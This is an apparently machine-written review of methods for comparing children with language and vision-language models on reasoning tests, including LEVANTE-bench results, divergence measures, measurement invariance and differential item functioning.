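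Lampinen argues that tuning a model's prompt can be fair if the instructions for people were tuned too. When researchers have refined those instructions through pilot studies, models may deserve the same effort. This seems right, but researchers who tune a prompt should also spend comparable effort on the children's instructions, or else report the model's average over several reasonable wordings. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, likewise call for more rigor on the human side of such comparisons.

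A model may also be better prepared than its prompt suggests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a growing set of practices in which developers use knowledge of evaluation tasks during training. This distorts comparisons, though it isn't cheating, since the model need not see the actual test questions. A model without any examples in its prompt may still have had far more practice with multiple-choice analogies than a child who has just done two. The Dutch children also had some practice from earlier rounds of the game.

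### Whether the gaps persist in reasoning models

Hu and Frank's finding suggests that how a question is asked should matter less for today's much stronger models. But they tested base models, and most people now use models trained further to follow instructions or to reason before answering. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers is also less informative for a model that reasons before answering, because those probabilities change as it reasons.

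The format of a test can hide what a base model can do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the solver understands that someone can believe something untrue. One base model couldn't answer in the required format, but the probabilities it gave to the possible completions reflected the right answer.

With reasoning models, a more important obstacle is how much a test lets them write before answering. Millière and Rathkopf argue that failing under a tight limit is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the same model may succeed when it can write more. They describe an experimental model that repeats its internal computation before choosing a word. When it had to identify what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, it favored "jars" after a few repetitions and correctly favored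 "glow sticks" after more.

This kind of gap persists in 2026. On the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors at high reasoning effort than at low effort. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point in its title about tests of how well models understand other people's minds. But more reasoning doesn't prevent every error, as Gemini 4 Carbon's visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

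A model may also misunderstand the task. In an n-back task, the solver sees a series of items and reports whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse when n rose from 2 to 3, and one group of researchers took this as a sign of limited working memory, like that of humans. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raise the possibility that models do badly on such tasks because they don't understand the instructions.

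If task demands mainly hold back weaker solvers, they will usually lower a seven-year-old's score more than that of a leading 2026 model. Most of the fairness arguments date from a time when critics were quick to dismiss models, but they are now also a reason for researchers to be more careful with the children.

### One analogy, two procedures

Suppose a researcher wants to ask a seven-year-old and a model "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?", with the options coop, egg, feather, beak and corn. She could use identical wording for both, or try to give both an equal chance to show what they can do.

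| | Identical wording, both solvers | Equivalent opportunity, child | Equivalent opportunity, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The same written question | An adult reads the question and options aloud | The written question |
| Practice | None | Two other analogies, with the answers explained | The same two analogies and explanations in the prompt |
| Instructions | One version | The best of three versions, tried on other children | The best of three versions, tried on other items |
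| Working | An immediate answer | Time to think | Room to reason before answering |
| Knowledge check | None | "Where do chickens sleep?", asked afterwards | The same question in a separate conversation |

The researcher does not explain in either procedure that a horse lives in a stable, because working out that relation is part of the test.

To see how the procedure could affect the result, let u be the chance that a solver reads and understands the question, and a the chance of solving the analogy after understanding it. A solver who doesn't understand guesses among five options, so the chance of a correct answer is

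P = u × a + (1 − u) × 0.2

Suppose a, the chance of answering correctly when the question is understood, is 0.80 for seven-year-olds and 0.70 for the model, and the chance of answering correctly without understanding is 0.20 for both. With identical wording, u, the chance of understanding the question, is 0.60 for the children and 0.95 for the model. The children then answer correctly 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56% of the time, and the model about 68%. If the second procedure raises u to 0.95 for the children and 1 for the model, the children score higher than the model, at 77% to 70%.

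These numbers are invented, but they show why identical wording isn't neutral. Identical wording is the right choice for finding out who does better on a particular printed test. The second procedure is better for comparing reasoning, but it requires judgment about what counts as equivalent. Because a researcher could keep adjusting it until her preferred side won, she should settle the details in advance and run both procedures, with different children in each. A score of 56% alone could mean that the children understood every word and solved 56% of the analogies. If the score rose to 77% when an adult read the question aloud and explained two examples, that would show that many children had been held back by something other than not knowing about chickens and coops.

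## Six validated children's tasks given to vision-language models

*LEVANTE-bench*, by Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, uses tasks that psychologists had already checked on more than a thousand children, whereas most of the children's scores described so far come from tests that researchers wrote or adapted for a single study. The tasks come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an international project that publishes free tests of children's learning and development. The sample has 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, with 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They gave 309,108 answers, or about 200 each, compared with 420 answers in total in KiVA's main child baseline.

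The researchers gave six of the tasks to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

| Task | What the solver does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Identifies and compares numbers, does arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Picks the missing piece of a 3×3 pattern of shapes | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about what characters in a story believe or feel | 2–4 |
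| Mental rotation | Tells a rotated shape from its mirror image | 2 |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to a picture | 4 |

Only matrix reasoning is close to an analogy test. The solver must work out how the shapes change across the complete rows and make the last row change in the same way, much as in the digit puzzles that Hu and Frank gave to base models. The other five tasks provide scores to compare with the matrix scores. If a model does badly on matrices but well on vocabulary, and the children don't show the same gap, the model probably has a particular problem with matrices.

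The smallest model, a version of SmolVLM 2, has 256 million parameters. The largest open model has 38 billion, and the three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) are probably much larger. All of them are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model answered every item at least ten times in the main English test, with the options in a new order each time.

### What the validation covered

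*Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* (Kachergis, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tasks on 1,034 children from the same three countries. According to LEVANTE's summary, scores rose with age, the tasks separated children across a range of ability, and scores were related to other measures in the directions theory predicts. LEVANTE calls this initial evidence and is still developing the tasks.

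LEVANTE's *Pilot psychometric goals* lists the checks that the project planned. The table gives four of them, with the closest equivalent for a model.

| Check | Goal for children | Closest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Scores correlate above 0.3 with age | A correlation with model size or amount of training |
| Retest reliability | Above 0.60 after a week to a month | Repeated runs of the same model |
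| External validity | Correlation above 0.6 with school grades or similar measures | A correlation with other tests of the same ability in models |
| Item bias | No items that work differently by culture or gender | No items that work differently for children and models |

None of the checks on children answers the question in the third column. Larger models score higher on matrix reasoning, for example, but they score higher on nearly everything, so this is weak evidence that the matrix score measures reasoning in them. Improvement with age is weak evidence in children for the same reason, because they get better at nearly everything between five and twelve. LEVANTE therefore has good reason to seek several kinds of evidence, most of which are missing for models.

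Chierchia and colleagues (2019) made the matrix puzzles for adolescents and adults in *The matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, using shapes that vary in form, color, size and position. *Task Engagement in Matrix Reasoning Performance* compares samples from China and the United Kingdom and reports that the items worked in largely the same way across them. This is encouraging for comparisons between groups of people, but two such groups have much more in common with each other than either has with a vision-language model.

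Even for children, the difficulty values behind a validated test may need correcting. LEVANTE's tests are adaptive, like the Dutch word game, so the computer relies on these values to choose questions. Xiao (2026) explains in *When Your Ruler Is Wrong* that some of the early values were placeholders. In the math task, 342 items shared 23 values. The project later estimated the difficulties properly and rescored the children's existing answers. On matrix reasoning, the old and new scores correlated at 0.89, and the scores' correlation with age rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Children's rankings on this task changed most in Germany, while the largest shifts in math were in Colombia. If a set of difficulty values can suit children in one country better than in another, there is little reason to assume that it suits a model.

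The tasks also changed somewhat for the models. According to LEVANTE's *core-tasks*, children doing the original sentence task listen to a sentence and choose a picture. The models received the sentence as text, so the task no longer tested listening. In matrix reasoning, according to LEVANTE's *Pattern matching*, the program replays the instructions if a child gets the first two problems wrong. The models got a short written prompt, with no second explanation.

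### Which tasks are hard

Tan and colleagues compared children and models at three levels, starting with the difficulty of whole tasks, because a total score can't show whether the two groups struggle with the same things.

Because the tests are adaptive, the researchers used a version of the Rasch formula to predict how each child would do on every item, including those the child never saw, and averaged the predictions. Their version sets the minimum chance of success at the guessing rate. With four options, a child whose ability is three units below an item's difficulty has a predicted chance of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 29%. Unlike the Dutch scores for seven-year-olds, these predictions can't fall below the guessing rate, even when a tempting wrong option makes young children do worse than guessing.

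The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and math, and poorly on matrix reasoning. All were close to chance on mental rotation. The larger and more accurate models tended to match the children's order of task difficulty more closely, but even the commercial ones matched it less well than two random halves of the children matched each other. Most of this gap seems to come from the models' high vocabulary scores and very low mental rotation scores.

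Comparison at this level uses six data points per model, so a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test. A task's difficulty also depends on which items it includes. GPT 5.3 got every math item in the item-level analysis right, so adding 20 more fraction problems would make the task harder for children but might not change GPT 5.3's score.

### Which items are hard

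The second level is a comparison, within each task, of which items are hard for children and which are hard for models. If these differ, that is evidence against the test measuring the same ability in both, even when the total scores are equal.

The correlations between item easiness for children and accuracy for models were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. Their size is hard to interpret because Tan and colleagues report how well two halves of the children agree with each other for whole tasks, but not for items. Random error in the difficulty estimates and in the accuracies, which are based on ten runs, also lowers the correlations.

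The results by item type suggest why the correlations are low. Compared with models, children did relatively well on addition and on finding missing numbers in a sequence, and relatively badly on multiplication and fractions. The models did worst on math items that required counting objects in a picture. This fits the visual weaknesses that other studies found, and children's scores on the same items presumably depend much less on eyesight.

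In theory of mind, children found some types of question harder than others, while models did about equally well on all three types. In mental rotation, people did better on flat shapes than on three-dimensional ones, while models showed the reverse. The models' result is doubtful because they all scored near chance, so the difference may only reflect guessing. Models matched humans most closely in sentence understanding.

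Tan and colleagues conclude that items "may function differentially" between models and humans, especially in reasoning. They suspect differential item functioning but haven't shown it, because a formal test of invariance would first match children and models on ability, and they compared averages without doing so.

This level of comparison stops working when a model gets everything right. The math scores of GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't vary, so they couldn't be correlated with anything. As models improve, the same will happen on other tasks unless the researchers add harder items, which five-year-olds couldn't do.

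### Which mistakes they make

The third level tests whether children and models choose the same wrong answers. The method comes from DevBench, an earlier set of language tests by several of the same researchers for comparing models with children. For each item, it compares the share of children who chose each option with the share of runs in which the model chose it.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

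D(d ‖ m) = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the share of children who chose option i, mᵢ is the share of the model's runs that did, and the sum covers all the options. The divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose 60% of children choose the first of four options, 20% the second and 10% each of the others, and the model's shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Then

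D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0 + 0 ≈ −0.092 + 0.139 ≈ 0.05

which is a close match.

If the model never chooses an option that some children chose, the formula divides by zero. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues add a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², to each share. Suppose a model always chooses the first option. The children's shares are the same as before, and now

D ≈ 0.6 ln(0.6/1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/10⁻¹²) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/10⁻¹²) ≈ −0.31 + 5.20 + 5.07 ≈ 10

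So a model that always gives the children's most popular answer scores about 200 times worse than the model in the first example. Almost all of the divergence of 10 comes from the constant. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the same answers would give a divergence of 4.4. Another common method adds one imaginary answer to each option. After ten runs, this would change the model's shares to 11/14, 1/14, 1/14 and 1/14 and give a divergence of 0.11.

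The choice of constant can reverse a ranking. A model that guesses at random chooses each option 25% of the time in the long run, which gives a divergence of 0.30 from the same children. This guesser looks far more childlike than the model that always picks the first option when the constant is 10⁻¹², but less childlike when one imaginary answer is added per option.

This measure therefore penalizes consistent answers. Each percentage point of children who chose an option that the model never chose raises the divergence by about 0.25, so a model that always answers correctly is penalized for every child who got the item wrong. Even a model that chose options with the same probabilities as the children, at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, would miss at least one option in about 65% of sets of ten runs. Its divergence would then usually be at least 2 instead of close to 0.

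The documentation in langcog's *LEVANTE VLM Benchmark*, the study's code, describes a calculation that uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of counts of its answers. That would mostly avoid the problem, because those probabilities are seldom exactly zero. The paper, however, describes counting answers over several runs.

### Small models and weaker children

Stronger children get harder items, so their answers aren't directly comparable with those of weaker children. Tan and colleagues therefore grouped children by ability, in steps of one unit on the Rasch scale, and compared each model with each group. They left out items that fewer than ten children in a group had answered.

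In math, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closer to high-ability children and the smallest models to low-ability children, who were often younger. DevBench had found a similar pattern. The researchers take this to suggest that small models, though less accurate, can match the errors of weaker children.

But the same pattern would appear if small models guessed and large models were always right. The table shows the divergence for three invented groups of children. It lists the correct option first and uses the constant of 10⁻¹².

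| Children's choices | Model that guesses at random | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.05 | 15.2 |
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 10.0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.22 | 0.66 |

The guesser is closest to the weakest group and the perfect model is closest to the strongest, even though the guesser picks its wrong answers at random and the perfect model makes no errors. Real models fall between the two, and some may well share particular errors with young children. To show that, researchers would have to compare only the wrong answers, as Johnson and colleagues did for the Dutch analogies.

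Guessing may also explain why the divergence was low for every model on mental rotation, where the models were near chance. A model that tended to choose option A would also appear to be guessing, because the researchers changed the order of the options between runs, which would spread its answers evenly over the shapes.

On matrix reasoning, by contrast, how closely a model's answers matched the children's depended on the particular model rather than its size. Most models matched children in each ability group about equally closely, though the largest models were among the exceptions. For most models, then, the matrix results don't support a description such as "reasons like a weaker child". Even if these models had matched weaker children more closely, guessing could have produced that pattern.

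### Matrix scores and the wording of the prompt

*What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?* (2024) reported that vision-language models did worse than people on matrix puzzles. In LEVANTE-bench, accuracy rose with model size, but even the commercial models struggled.

Before the main test, the researchers tried different prompts on some of the smaller models. They changed the layout, added hints, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model it was an expert in the task. The results for the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model InternVL show how much the wording matters on matrix reasoning.

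| | InternVL 2B | InternVL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 38.0% | 44.3% |
| Best prompt | 41.8% (structured layout and hints) | 57.0% (structured layout and expert) |
| Worst prompt | 17.7% (expert) | 44.3% (basic) |
| Best minus worst | 24.1 points | 12.7 points |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 79 puzzles, so the spread is 19 puzzles for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. Guessing would get about 20 right. With the basic prompt, the smaller model got 30 right, somewhat better than guessing. Telling it that it was an expert lowered this to 14, slightly worse than guessing.

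Such a sentence probably changed how the model answered rather than removing its ability to reason about shapes. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't read some of the answers. The researchers found this problem with step-by-step reasoning, which lowered the matrix reasoning scores of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters by 7.6 points. These models used up their allowance of tokens before giving a readable answer.

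The wording also affects the gap between the two models. InternVL 8B leads InternVL 2B by 6 points with the basic prompt, by 15 when each model gets its own best prompt, and by 39 with the prompts that used expert wording. Some of the differences between prompts must be chance, since a score of around 50% on 79 puzzles has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Picking the best and worst prompts after seeing the scores also exaggerates the spread.

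For the main test, the researchers gave all the models the same minimal prompt. They chose it by comparing prompts' worst-case results in a trial with five small models, where it did best on four of the six tasks. This is a sensible way to compare many models without tuning the prompt for each, but it is less satisfactory for comparing a model with children, because the best available estimate of what InternVL 8B can do on these puzzles may be closer to 57% than to 44%.

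The limit on answer length could also have lowered the main matrix scores. Open models had 1,024 tokens per answer and commercial ones 2,048, including any reasoning produced in a thinking mode. Working through eight cells of shapes that vary in four ways can take more than that. Rerunning the matrix task with a much higher limit would show how much of the models' difficulty comes from the limit.

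Prompts that change 10 or 19 answers out of 79 probably also change which puzzles are hard for a model. Correlating a model's item scores under one prompt with its scores under another would test this. If that correlation were weak, the model's weak agreement with children would be little evidence that different puzzles are hard for each.

### Children who can't be compared with each other

LEVANTE tells researchers not to compare the ability of children at different sites, and its blog says that comparing countries is not a valid use of the data. The Colombian children did the tasks at school, the Canadian children in a laboratory and the German children at home. The project also recruited them differently. In *Philosophy of measurement, data analysis, and interpretation*, Cardinal explains that one pilot site used tablets in the classroom, while families at another volunteered through an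 online database and used whatever computer or tablet they had. A gap between two sites could come from any of these differences, and LEVANTE calls such gaps "uninterpretable".

The differences between a child and a model are larger. A German child at home and a Colombian child at school both hear instructions, see the puzzle on a screen and tap an answer. A model gets a written prompt and an image resized to 512 by 512 pixels, and returns a letter in a fixed format. If the difference between testing at home and at school is enough to rule out comparing average scores, these larger differences should be too. These data would therefore not justify a statement such as "this model reasons at the level of a nine-year-old", however many children took part.

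It also isn't obvious which children the models should match. About two thirds of the sample is Colombian, although not every Colombian child did every task, so an average over all the children depends partly on how many each site recruited. The main model results are for English, while most of the children did the tasks in Spanish or German. The difference in language matters little for the shapes in a matrix puzzle but more for vocabulary, because a word can be common in one language and rare in another.

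Tan and colleagues say that their results don't center on absolute performance, and their three levels of comparison partly address the problem of differences in procedure. If children at one site score lower on every item because their tablets are slow, the order of the items from easy to hard can stay the same. Cardinal similarly says that differences in procedure distort correlations within a site less obviously than averages, but that these correlations still require caution. A change of procedure can affect some items more than others. Shrinking the images, for instance, hurts performance more on puzzles with small shapes than on those with large shapes.

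The three sites could also provide a baseline, which the item-level comparison lacks. Researchers could correlate how hard each matrix puzzle was for German children with how hard it was for Colombian children, then do the same for each model and each group of children. The first correlation would show how closely the pattern of difficulty matches between two groups of children with different schools, languages and devices. A model whose correlation with German children was about as high would have passed a demanding test, whatever its total score.

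## Statistical tests of whether items work the same way in people and models

Tan and colleagues suspected that some LEVANTE items work differently for children and models. Psychologists have standard procedures for testing this, which either check a whole test for measurement invariance or look for differential item functioning (DIF) in one item at a time.

### Checking a whole test in steps

Suppose a test gives each solver separate scores for analogies about categories, causes, and parts and wholes. If all three measure one ability, ξ, each score X should follow a formula like this:

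X = α + λξ + ε

The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept, α, is the expected score at an ability of zero, and ε covers everything else, such as luck. Researchers estimate these numbers from the solvers' scores with a method called confirmatory factor analysis. They then check how much the two groups have in common:

1. Same structure (configural invariance): the same scores reflect the same abilities in both groups, whatever the exact numbers.
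2. Same loadings (metric invariance): each score rises equally fast with ability in both groups.
3. Same intercepts (scalar invariance): solvers of equal ability have the same expected scores.
4. Same residual variance: luck and other influences vary the scores equally in both groups.

This invented example shows why the third step matters.

| Group | Intercept | Loading | Expected score at ability 2 | Expected score at ability 4 |
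|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Models with the same loading and intercept | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Models with the same loading only | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Models with a different loading | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |

If an item has the same loading for models and children but an intercept two points higher for models, models will score two points more on it than children of equal ability. Comparing average scores would then wrongly suggest that the models have more ability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until the third step, equal intercepts, holds.

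At each step, researchers force one more set of numbers to be equal and see how much worse the formula fits. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which compares simulated questionnaire answers with real ones, allows a change per step of at most 0.010 in the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit, and at most 0.015 in the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is a perfect fit.

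### Checking one item

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts children and models into bands by their scores on the other items, then compares how the two groups do on the item being tested within each band. In an invented example, 200 children and 100 models answer one analogy item.

| Score on the other items | Children right | Children wrong | Models right | Models wrong | Children's odds ÷ models' odds |
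|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 48 | 32 | 8 | 12 | 2.25 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 56 | 14 | 2.25 |

The children do better than the models on this item in every band. The models lead overall, with 66% right against the children's 53%, only because most of them are in the high band.

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio. If A and B are the numbers of children right and wrong, C and D the same for models, and N everyone in the band, then

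α_MH = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) ≈ 11.47 / 4.90 ≈ 2.3

This α is unrelated to the intercept. At equal ability, the children's odds of a correct answer are about 2.3 times the models'. By a common convention, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible, one from 1.5 to 2 is moderate, and anything higher is large, with the limits inverted when the item favors the other group. The result is also statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) if the 300 solvers are independent of one another.

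Logistic regression is the main alternative to the Mantel-Haenszel test. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer from the score on the other items, the solver's group (person or model), and the product of the two. If group has an effect but the product does not, the item favors one group at every level of ability. If the product has an effect, the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability, which Mantel-Haenszel can miss.

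The Mantel-Haenszel method and logistic regression can give very different estimates of DIF from the same data. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023) compares pupils in grades 3–4 with pupils in grades 5–6. On each of the first eight items, the effect was large by Mantel-Haenszel but negligible by logistic regression. A report of "large" DIF therefore means little unless readers know which method was used.

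Both methods match test-takers on ability using the other items, so they still miss an advantage that helps models equally on every item.

### Personality questionnaires given to models

The best-known attempt to check invariance between people and language models used personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first tested whether models agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. They measured this tendency on a five-point scale and compared the models with more than a million people. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4's score was not statistically significantly different from people's, since about one person in ten agrees with opposite statements as much as it did.

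They then had each model fill in another questionnaire 100 times, each time playing a different invented person. The questions fall into five groups in people's answers, one for each of five personality traits, but they did not in the models' answers. The table shows how well three versions of the human theory fitted the models' answers, as measured by the CFI. The researchers considered a CFI of 0.95 acceptable.

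| Solver | One factor per trait | Three sub-factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The researchers conclude that the questionnaire is not invariant between people and these models. They did not run the step-by-step comparison, because it makes sense only if the theory fits each group separately. People's answers also miss the 0.95 threshold in all three versions, and GPT-4's answers fit as well as people's in the first, so missing it is not by itself evidence of a difference. Adding sub-factors provides stronger evidence, because it improved the fit for people and made it much worse for GPT-4.

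In the same study, Llama 2's answers were more internally consistent than people's (a reliability of 0.94 against 0.87), although the human theory fitted them very badly. A model could likewise get consistent scores on an analogy test even if the test measured something different in the model than in people.

Later results are more favorable to the models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models imitated specific people, and Gemma 4 31B's answers often grouped the questions as people's answers do. Other models did this less reliably, some only after several questions were removed. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that four older models generally met the usual validity criteria on a questionnaire about shopping recommendations, although Llama 2 fell short on one criterion. But a model that imitates people well should reproduce the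 patterns in their answers whether or not it has the trait, whereas on an analogy test it has to solve the problem itself.

### Chatbots compared with students

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested for DIF on two tests whose questions have right answers. One was a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students, and the other was the 40-item mathematical part of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, answered each test 20 times.

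Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. Logistic regression flagged 10 on each test. The two methods also differed on which group some items favored, as these four chemistry items show.

| Item | Students right | Chatbots right | Favored by logistic regression | Favored by Mantel-Haenszel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
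| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |

The Mantel-Haenszel labels are almost certainly reversed. The two methods give opposite directions for all 20 items that both flagged, and the eight chemistry items labeled as favoring chatbots are exactly the eight on which chatbots scored lower than students. The researchers treat the disagreement as real and explain that DIF can run against the raw scores. That can happen, as the invented example showed, but the groups had similar averages on the whole test (71% for students and 76% for chatbots), so matching on ability could hardly have reversed all of these results.

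The researchers had a better reason to prefer logistic regression. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times and ran both methods each time, so any flagged item was a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel produced scattered false alarms on both tests. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in more than 10% of the runs. Success on these items was barely related to success on the rest of the test, and the researchers recommend leaving such items out.

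Two chemistry experts then examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. Chatbots did relatively badly on items with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations, and relatively well on items where students often hold a misconception. The weakness on diagrams fits the visual errors that models make on picture analogies. However, the experts knew which group each item favored before they looked for an explanation, and they did not compare the flagged items with unflagged ones, some of which may also have had diagrams.

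An item flagged for differential item functioning (DIF) may still belong in the test. For example, reading diagrams is part of chemistry, so a chemistry test may include items that require it even if chatbots find them unusually hard. Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 items from US school tests in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* and found that many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. In an analogy test, items about causes might function differently for children and models because the two differ in causal reasoning, and removing those items would hide that difference.

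### Whether the same items are hard

If a test is invariant, the items that are hard for one group should also be hard for the other. This is easier to check than full invariance because it requires only each item's difficulty in each group. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) uses these difficulties to measure how closely language models resemble a human population.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared the share of people who answered each item correctly with the probability that each of 18 open models gave to the correct option. It used 549 reading, history and economics items from the US national school assessment and 504 Cambridge reading items for learners of English.

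The closest match was on Cambridge items for lower-intermediate learners, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Differences in difficulty for people therefore accounted for 10% to 31% of the variation in the models' probabilities (0.32² and 0.56²). The correlations for the US items were mostly weaker. On some fourth-grade history items they were negative, so the models' probabilities tended to be higher on items where children did worse. The correlations were no higher for larger models than for smaller ones.

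Reading items are the most similar of these to a verbal analogy test, and they produced some of the better matches between models and people. But even on these items, most of what made an item hard for a model had little to do with what made it hard for people.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used far more models and reached a stronger conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. They ranked the questions in six AI tests by difficulty, using the answers of more than 4,300 models for each test, and found that the rankings barely matched human measures of difficulty. Those measures were school grades, expert ratings, the length of questions and answers, and the number of reasoning steps. None of them measures how many people get a question right, and a long question can be easy. The number of steps may also be a poor measure, since it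 correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another.

To find out which items are hard for children, researchers need to test children rather than ask a model. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that all the language models tested had trouble recognizing hard items on a reading and writing test, and that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

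### Items that change between models and languages

Test items may not work the same way in all language models, which is a problem for comparisons between children and models because they treat the models as a single group. In their audit of the MMLU exam, Paquin and Jain used the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare other model families with Llama, and found moderate or large differential item functioning (DIF) in 30% of the items for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Item difficulties estimated from 99 older models correlated at 0.83 with those from 606 newer ones. An item could therefore appear to favor children over models with one selection of models but not with another.

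The audit's main claim, that the total score mostly reflects recall of facts, has less support. The question features that Paquin and Jain used to distinguish recall from reasoning explain only about 7% of the differences in difficulty among science and mathematics items, and 4% among the others. They also warn that choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss 22% of the top 50 in science and mathematics. But when they grouped the exam's subjects at random, the average share missed was also about 22%, so this doesn't show that science and mathematics are special.

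Translation can change items too, which matters because many children's tests are in different languages from the tests given to models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers put all the languages on one scale, using the quarter of the items whose difficulty changed least as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder than expected from the anchors.

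On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had shifted in difficulty relative to English. If the anchor items are counted as stable, these are about 36% and 24% of all items. The average shift in mathematics was 1.14 units on the Rasch scale, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24%. The same models answered the same questions in each language, so differences in ability or type of solver cannot explain the shifts. A study that tested Dutch children in Dutch and models in English could easily mistake an effect of translation for a difference between children and models.

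### Finding wrong answer keys

Statistics can also help find items with errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. On a sound item, solvers who do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than those who do badly. A wrong key tends to reverse this, because strong solvers choose the correct option and lose the point. Researchers therefore look for items whose scores have a low or negative correlation with scores on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues, like many test developers, consider 0.20 the minimum acceptable correlation.

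A low correlation is only a reason to look at an item more closely. The three unstable chemistry items had correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, but between 92% and 94% of the students got them right. With so few wrong answers, even a good item may not separate strong students from weak ones.

An item's difficulty can also suggest that it is faulty. Paquin and Jain matched their data to an earlier review of 5,984 MMLU items, which had found errors in 374. For models, the faulty items were nearly two units harder on average than the sound ones. But an item can also be hard for good reasons, so difficulty is best used together with the correlation. In the Dutch analogy test, raters checked only items of extreme difficulty. The correlations between success on an item and the children's ability ratings might reveal further faulty items.

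An error in an item's answer key usually lowers the stronger group's score more. Suppose an item has five options, 60% of children and 90% of models choose the correct one, and the rest spread their choices evenly over the other four. If the key marks one of those four as correct, the children's score on the item falls from 60% to 10% and the models' from 90% to 2.5%. If 5% of a test's items have this fault, the children's total falls by about 2.5 percentage points and the models' by about 4.4, so the test understates the models' lead.

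An error in the answer key can raise scores in at least two cases. A model that has memorized a published key may give the wrong answer it lists. Young children may gain if the key lists the associative answer, such as "egg" instead of "coop" for the chicken analogy. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by looking at which option each group chose.

### What counts as a sample of models

All of these procedures assume that the answers come from many separate individuals. That is reasonable for 931 students, but not for 120 sets of answers from six chatbots, because a chatbot that misreads a diagram will probably misread it in most of its 20 runs.

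A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information such answers contain. With n answers in total, m from each model, and a correlation of ρ between two runs of the same model on the same item, the number of independent answers is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

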